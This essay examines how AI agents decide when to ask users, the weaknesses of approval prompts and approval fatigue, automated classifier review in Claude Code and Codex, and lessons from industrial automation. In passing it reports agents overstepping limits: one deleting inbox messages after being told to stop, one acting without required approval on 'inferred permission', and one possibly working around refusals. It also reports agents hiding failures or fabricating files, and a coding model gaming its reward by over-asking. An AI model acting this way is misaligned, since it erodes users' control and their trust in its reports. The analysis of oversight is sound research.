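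Many small actions can add up to a large nuisance. Suppose an assistant leaves 20 drafts a day for the concentrating user in the last row of the table, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being wanted. Each draft has an expected gain of 0.6, so under the rule the assistant leaves all of them. But the user then has about 12 unwanted drafts to delete every day. If the growing pile raises the loss per unwanted draft from 3 to 5, each draft has an expected loss of 0.6. An assistant that judges its actions one at a time will miss this unless it keeps count of how often it has bothered the user.

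### Interrupting programmers

Recent experiments with proactive programming assistants, which offer help without being asked, show several of these problems. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of an assistant on 18 programmers. The first mainly answered requests. The second also sent messages and edited code when it detected certain events. The third added a visible cursor that showed where the AI was working, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

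The proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Programmers used 53.3 per cent of these interventions, ignored or did not notice 34.7 per cent, and found 12.1 per cent disruptive. They responded most often when the assistant stepped in after they had changed several lines (73.1 per cent), and fairly often after they had run the program (66.7 per cent). The assistant sometimes misread other signals. It offered help when programmers stopped typing, but they were often thinking hard. It treated comments in the code as requests, although some people wrote them as notes to themselves, and it reacted when people selected lines just to focus on them.

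The assistant also sent 107 messages when programmers finished a block of code, often just to acknowledge it and offer more help. Programmers ignored about half of these messages. Each took only a moment to read, but after enough of them people got used to ignoring the assistant.

Programmers took about 19 or 20 seconds per interaction to make sense of the AI's output when it was proactive, compared with 34.5 seconds when it waited for requests, but they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the plain proactive version and 3.78 for the proactive version with a visible cursor. The difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance. The assistant could also ask at a good time and then ignore the answer. One participant recalled that it asked which of them should deal with an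 import statement, then wrote the statement itself after the participant had offered to do it.

In the laboratory, the programmers worked on set tasks for no more than 30 minutes each. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed professional developers for five days of their normal work. An assistant built into a JetBrains code editor offered to improve the quality of their code at three kinds of moment. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of its 155 offers just after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history, and with 46 per cent of its 35 offers after they gave the AI an unclear instruction. Just after rejecting one of the AI's edits, they engaged with only 31 per cent of 39 offers and dismissed 62 per cent, and one developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

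Both studies suggest that people are more receptive when they have just finished a step. The field study is weaker evidence about timing than its figures imply, because the assistant offered different help at each moment. Developers may have preferred a review of a finished change to a second attempt at an edit they had rejected. Use of the assistant also fell from 18 machines to 8 over the five days, so the steady rates of engagement partly reflect who was still using it. Developers responded to proactive suggestions in 45.4 seconds on average and to requested ones in 101.4 seconds, but the requested ones may have dealt with harder problems.

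A designer can also make interruptions less disruptive. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), suggestions appeared as small tags beside the text and faded if the writer did not open them. Writers found this unintrusive. The fading tags reduce c in the rule, so the assistant can offer help when it is less sure the writer wants it.

### Do language models know when to ask?

An agent carrying out a long task has the opposite problem if it never asks about incomplete instructions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and gave agents a simulated user who could supply it. On 100 tasks that required outside tools, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 per cent. Asking questions raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 completed in at least one of three attempts from 42 to 74 per cent, and Gemini's from 44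 to 65 per cent. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The same experiment shows that a model can adjust how often it asks questions when told how much an interruption would bother the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 when the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed. With the executive, the agent's scores still improved about two-thirds as much.

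Counting questions does not show whether an agent asked the right ones. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), each of 300 programming and database tasks contains three to five gaps that the agent cannot fill by searching or guessing. One task requires the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Recall is the share of gaps that an agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. The table gives the results for the database tasks as percentages. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

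| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |

The GPT models mostly proceeded as if they had the answer. Gemini found more of the gaps but asked many irrelevant questions. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask. Pass rates are a harsh measure because an agent fails the whole task if it misses a single gap. Newer models do better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra 65.32.

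An agent often cannot ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it identified fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had begun to work, so a single round of questions before a long task would miss them.

Agents are particularly bad at asking about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, with the goal, context or constraints left vague or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that feeds information to a model and carries out its actions. With full instructions, agents completed 77 per cent of runs and almost always obeyed the constraints. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents still completed 77.5 per cent of runs, but they obeyed the constraints in only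 4.7 per cent, and no run both completed the task and obeyed them.

The test partly causes that result, because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them. It still shows why a user should state any limits before the work begins. An agent that hasn't been told its goal may notice that it cannot continue, but nothing stops an agent that hasn't been told a limit from finishing the task in a forbidden way. In terms of the decision rule, the agent does not know that c is large, so it sees no reason to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents given vague instructions for managing software systems failed in related ways, acting on the wrong target or doing more than the user intended.

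How often an agent asks also depends on its harness as well as its model. In three of the four harnesses in *AM-Bench*, agents asked in an average of 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 26.6 per cent in the fourth. A company can therefore change how often its agent consults people without training a new model. An agent may also need to request approval or report that a job is impossible. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes tasks that require these responses, and the best system it tested succeeded on 48.6 per cent of its 516 tasks.

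### Training a model to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They trained a model with two separate rewards, one for correctly judging whether a request was ambiguous and one based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer. This model outperformed larger ones on three question-answering tests. Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases, including clear ones.

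Training can also teach a model to ask for the wrong reason. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that Cursor trained on how real users responded to it. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, but asking a question carried no penalty, so the model learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. It would have made fewer and fewer edits, but the developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

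## Approving an agent's actions one by one

The calculation for asking first assumed that the user always answers correctly, and many agents depend on that answer. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A user in the approver role spends much of their time answering these prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during a task.

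### What a prompt shows

A coding agent's approval prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run or the file it wants to change. A command, which is a line of text that tells the computer what to do, may reveal little about the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 incident reports the paper analysed.

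To judge an approval prompt, a user needs to know what the action will do, whether they could undo it, and whether it belongs to the task they set. The answers often depend on what the agent has already done. Deleting a folder of temporary files is sensible after a test run, but not if the agent has just moved the only copy of the results there. Mitchell and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to keep the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state in mind at every prompt, and that current interfaces do little to help.

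Many people don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

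Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent against 43 per cent).

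Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but cautious people may also be more likely to read diffs.

### How users remove prompts

Users who tire of prompts can turn many of them off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets them write three kinds of rule, according to its documentation. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule always triggers a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a user allows the agent to read every file in a project but denies it the password file, the deny rule blocks that file and the agent can read the rest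 without asking.

The software enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, but a model can fail to follow a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

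Many allow rules are very broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules covered anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing every command. Wang and colleagues add that such permissions tend to accumulate, because people keep clicking "always allow" and no product they examined had a principled way to narrow them later.

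Users can also auto-approve everything. In Claude Code's bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts, although Anthropic notes that deny rules still apply. A quarter of interactive sessions began in this mode. People accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incident reports in the paper.

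### How well people judge prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. The main sign Anthropic cites is that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of commands. The automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves around 99 per cent of the requests that reach it, and boredom cannot explain that rate. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different one. A study would need to include bad commands to test whether people notice them.

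Anthropic did this with 1,053 testers it hired through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers blocked about 17 per cent of commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

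These results should be read with caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining a decision about its own product. The testers had no project or data of their own at stake and therefore had less reason to read closely than a developer who could lose a database. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people at different points. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless one.

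Even so, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. The check is probably better than developers at spotting commands this obviously dangerous, but the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often people catch problems in ordinary work.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with automated review. But flagged sessions are unusual, and users who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

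People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those asked about every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the 7. They had fewer prompts to answer than many of Anthropic's testers, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Problems were also easier to expect, because more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. But it was less clear which actions should be blocked. One was to add $12 of travel insurance to a trip, and some people who approved it may have wanted the insurance.

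### When the reviewer misses things

The meeting invitation example can show how much a reviewer's mistakes matter. As before, p is the probability that the user wants the invitation sent. Sending it is worth 10 if they do and −20 if they don't, doing nothing is worth 4 if they do and 10 if they don't, and asking a question subtracts 1.5. Now suppose the user approves every invitation they want but catches only a share q of those they don't want.

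Asking about a wanted invitation is still worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. If the invitation is unwanted, the user stops it with probability q and otherwise lets it go out, so asking is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) − 1.5, or 30q − 21.5. The expected value of asking is therefore

8.5p + (1 − p)(30q − 21.5)

Asking is better than sending when p is below 1 − 0.05 ÷ q, and better than doing nothing when p is above (31.5 − 30q) ÷ (36 − 30q). The table shows how the range of p in which asking is best shrinks as the user misses more.

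| Share of unwanted invitations caught (q) | Do nothing | Ask | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect reviewer) | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 0.596 (the share in Yan's experiment) | below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 0.136 (the share in Anthropic's study) | below 0.83 | never | above 0.83 |

The two limits meet at q = 0.3, so asking can be the best choice only if the user catches more than 30 per cent of unwanted invitations. When p is 0.83, for example, sending and doing nothing are each worth 5. Asking a user who catches 13.6 per cent is worth about 4.2, because the question takes up their time and most unwanted invitations still go out.

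In general, if acting gains b when the user wants the action and loses c when they don't, and a question costs k, asking can be best only when

q > k(b + c) ÷ (bc)

Higher stakes hardly help an inattentive reviewer. The threshold here never falls below 0.25, however harmful an unwanted invitation is, because the assistant could avoid the harm by doing nothing.

This example illustrates the logic but is not an estimate, because the values are invented and the shares come from studies of quite different actions. The result also depends on the effort each question takes, which is lower for a user who clicks without reading. If that effort is set at only 0.5 per question, asking can be worthwhile once q is above 0.1.

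### Automated review as the default

Anthropic introduced automated review of Claude Code's actions in March 2026 as an optional preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Until then, users had to approve every command and file change unless they had changed their settings. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides which actions to allow and which to block.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that affects files outside the project, go to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever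 the first one flags.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let any code run, because dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

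OpenAI made a similar change in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in Codex that hands approval to a separate agent when an action would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with this option than with manual approval.

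Automated review then became the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, for new sessions on several individual and team plans, except for users who had set a different default (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends automated review well beyond programmers, although the data Anthropic published with the decision came from Claude Code.

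The change weakens one argument for keeping people in charge of approvals. In May, Wang and colleagues noted that all 21 products they examined relied on people in some way, and took this as evidence that automated judgement was not yet reliable enough. Their other main argument, which does not depend on what companies do, is that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and even a perfect model cannot work out a preference the user has never expressed.

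### Comparing the remedies

A designer who wants to keep people involved could start by asking them less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts and then becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the system asked about all 125 actions in the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64 per cent, the share that got through fell to 42 per cent. The benefit follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The decline among Anthropic's testers partly supports that assumption, but those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

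Yan's results are less encouraging, because users who saw fewer prompts still approved many actions that went beyond the task. In one version of the experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed only 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Users approved 46 per cent of those 7, slightly more than when they reviewed all 18 actions themselves. In another version, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When they were later asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this version blocked only about 40 per cent of such actions.

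If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, users could save their attention for the mistakes that matter most. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse an action, and how. But software can't always tell whether an action is reversible, and reversibility doesn't cover every harm. When an agent reads a private message, it changes nothing, but the reading can't be undone. People also differ over what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing reviewers with different attitudes. It labeled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 as a cautious one.

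Reviewing a plan takes one decision, while approving actions separately might take dozens. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though they may focus on the wrong things. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues missed most of the flaws in plausible plans, and a plan does not show exactly which commands the agent will later run. Checks at a few chosen points during the work can partly make up for these limits. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred such checks to a single one at the end, and they finished sooner with them. One said of the single check at the end, "I don't know which step to check."

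For actions that people can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. This is close to level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. It saves the user from approving harmless actions but relies on them to notice harmful ones. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents that have firm limits or whose actions are visible or reversible.

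| Remedy | What the user still does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Decides on selected actions | People may approve the rest just as readily |
| Prompts for irreversible actions only | Decides where a mistake would last | Misses reversible-looking harms, such as reading private data |
| Review of plans | Approves the approach | Plausible flaws are hard to see, and details come later |
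| Countdown and undo | Watches and corrects | Fails if the user notices too late |
| Automated review | Sets rules and handles repeated blocks | Has to guess what the user would accept |

Automated review has the best results against obviously dangerous commands and takes none of the user's attention. It can also be combined with the other remedies. A coding agent could sensibly have the user approve a plan at the start, use automated review and saved versions during the work, and prompt the user before the few actions that would be both serious and permanent. No study has tested that combination as a whole. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

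An organisation that keeps manual approval can at least test whether it works. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among an agent's actions and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance. Anthropic gave its paid testers much the same test.

### What the user loses when a classifier decides

A classifier can recognise a dangerous action and still misjudge whether the user agreed to it. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier in its auto mode on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as approval. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission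 to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

An action can also be safe but unwanted. If an assistant invites a colleague whom the user would rather not meet, a check for danger wouldn't stop it, because the invitation doesn't destroy or leak anything. An approval prompt would let the user decide whether to send it.

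Users may not know that an automated reviewer has made a decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. Once it created an email draft and, when they asked why, replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool or removing its access. Codex let users switch its automated reviewer on and off, but only for all tools in a session at once, so a user could not leave web searches to the reviewer and still make the decisions about email.

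A user's refusal can carry a meaning that a classifier's block does not. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to opening that file, or to any approach that needs the password. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex had respected the refusals or found a way around them. When a classifier blocks an action and the agent tries something else, the user may not learn that there was anything to object to.

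Approval prompts, even tedious ones, also help people follow what an agent is doing. Another interviewee found individual requests easy to understand but lost track of the agent after bypassing them. In the survey, 57.9 per cent wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. Such a record could restore some of this knowledge without interrupting people, if they read it.

Users can keep particular decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's settings guide, Claude Code applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before its classifier. A user who lets the classifier approve most commands can still require a prompt before the agent sends anything to another person. But users have to know in advance which decisions they want to keep. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they could write such rules, then approved most of the agent's requests.

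## Supervising an agent that works alone

A user who has switched off approval prompts can still supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong, or by doing something else and reading its report at the end. This is supervision by exception, in which the agent carries on unless the user steps in.

Someone who watches an agent work may catch a wrong assumption before the agent builds an hour of work on it. If they only read the agent's report afterward, they can only repair the damage, and only if the report mentions the mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell et al.) cites research in which agents hid their failures by substituting other sources or fabricating files. It suggests comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

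### The ironies of automation

People supervised machines this way in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. She observed that designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could and left the operators the tasks they could not automate. The operators usually had to watch the machinery and take over if it failed.

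Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to log the readings helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a 1987 airliner crash at Detroit that killed all but one of the people on board. The wing flaps were wrongly set for take-off, and the crew had relied on an automatic warning, which failed, instead of checking the flaps themselves.

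Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. If the designers installed a computer because it considers more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only decide whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" where human judgement was not good enough to begin with.

Taking over is hard too. Operators who have only monitored a process lose their feel for timing, so a formerly skilled one may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth around its target. They also don't know the current state of the process well enough. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

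Automatic control can hide a problem by compensating for it, so the fault may be well advanced by the time anyone notices. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilot had not noticed the engine trouble, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control.

Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained before automation, which later generations would not have. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practise on a simulator. The most reliable plants might need to spend the most on training, since their operators would get the least practice from real faults.

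An AI agent is in some ways easier to supervise than a chemical plant. A user can usually stop a coding agent without causing any damage and spend an hour working out what went wrong, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft in flight. Watching an agent is also less monotonous than watching a steady dial, but the user may be unable to keep up. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents produce plans, reasoning and tool results faster than people can review them.

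Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply with little change. A user who takes over a half-finished program has to understand code they did not write. Some errors, such as deleting a database with one command, happen too fast for anyone to interrupt. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

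### Experiments on being out of the loop

Kaber and Endsley call people "out of the loop" when they no longer control a system directly and only monitor it, or accept or reject what it does. They tested ten levels of automation on 30 students. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students scored points by eliminating them before they arrived. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Depending on the level, the computer might carry out their choices, help to devise the strategy, or run the whole task. In some trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and the students had to continue by hand. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was happening.

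Students did best when they devised the strategy alone and the computer only helped carry it out. They got through fewer boxes when they devised it with the computer, possibly because this overloaded them. Involving a person in more decisions can therefore worsen the joint result, even if it keeps the person better informed.

In an earlier experiment, Endsley and another colleague studied how people recover when an automated system fails. An expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, helped people with a navigation task and then stopped working. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions afterwards. The researchers thought their understanding had most likely suffered because they had gone from working things out to passively receiving answers. How much awareness people lost depended a good deal on how much control they had kept.

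The 18 pooled experiments behind the lumberjack effect suggest how common this pattern is. The analysts ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of 1 means a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
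| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages combine mixed results: situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result could be due to chance. The analysts found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without a greater risk after a failure, which counts against the common advice to choose a medium level.

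The risk seemed to grow sharply when a system went from analysing information to selecting the action. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. An agent that works alone is the riskier kind because it selects its own actions.

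These experiments mostly tested what people did once the automation had visibly stopped. An AI agent more often fails by continuing to work while doing the wrong thing. Its user has to notice the failure before recovering from it, so the results on recovery cover only part of the problem.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It drew on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only single tool calls on the API, such as a request to run a command or send a message.

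The median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Anthropic thinks experienced users were also trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work.

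People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table lists the most common reasons.

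| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
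| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stopped, it often asked the user to make a decision, such as which approach to take. This helps users who aren't watching closely, but only with problems the model recognises. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

On the API, about 80 per cent of 998,481 tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible. People had some involvement in 67 per cent of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come from more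 experienced users.

The API figures are rough because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The true share of calls with human involvement is therefore probably below 73 per cent, unless customers review the work later in ways Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. A lawyer checking a contract written by an agent may need as much expertise as it takes to write one.

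### Active monitoring or fewer checks?

Anthropic takes the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. In its account, new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users still interrupted only about 9 turns in 100, and the news site The Decoder wrote less favourably that they "grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often".

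A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approve cannot easily explain the whole rise. Let m be the percentage of turns that users interrupt when they approve actions manually, and a the percentage when they auto-approve. Suppose that neither rate changes with experience and that the two kinds of session contain equal numbers of turns. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5 and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9

which gives m = 1 and a = 21. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often in auto-approved sessions. Some gap is likely, since a person answering prompts can refuse an action without interrupting, but one this wide would be surprising. Other causes probably contribute. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not anyone is monitoring more carefully.

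In about a third of interruptions, users gave Claude context or corrections. If that share is the same for experienced users, they did this in about 3 turns out of 100. Many of the other interruptions came from people who were tired of waiting or ready to continue alone.

The figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop looking, but only limited evidence, because they count how often users intervene and don't measure how closely they watch. A user who watches closely and finds nothing wrong looks the same in the data as one who isn't watching. The figures also leave out the errors that users missed. A better test would plant harmless errors in auto-approved sessions and record how many users stopped the agent before the error had an effect.

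These users may not lose much protection by giving up approval prompts, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The change matters more for beginners. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so people usually had some experience before they let it run alone. Since automated review became the default for many new sessions in August 2026, beginners have started out stepping in only when something seems wrong, before they have learned when to interrupt.

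### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Anthropic's account implies that people get better at supervising an agent with practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can instead get worse, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who leaves work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations or build up knowledge of the subject, so over time they become less able to tell when the agent is wrong. Newcomers may never gain the skill. Experts are at risk when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

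Supervisors rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

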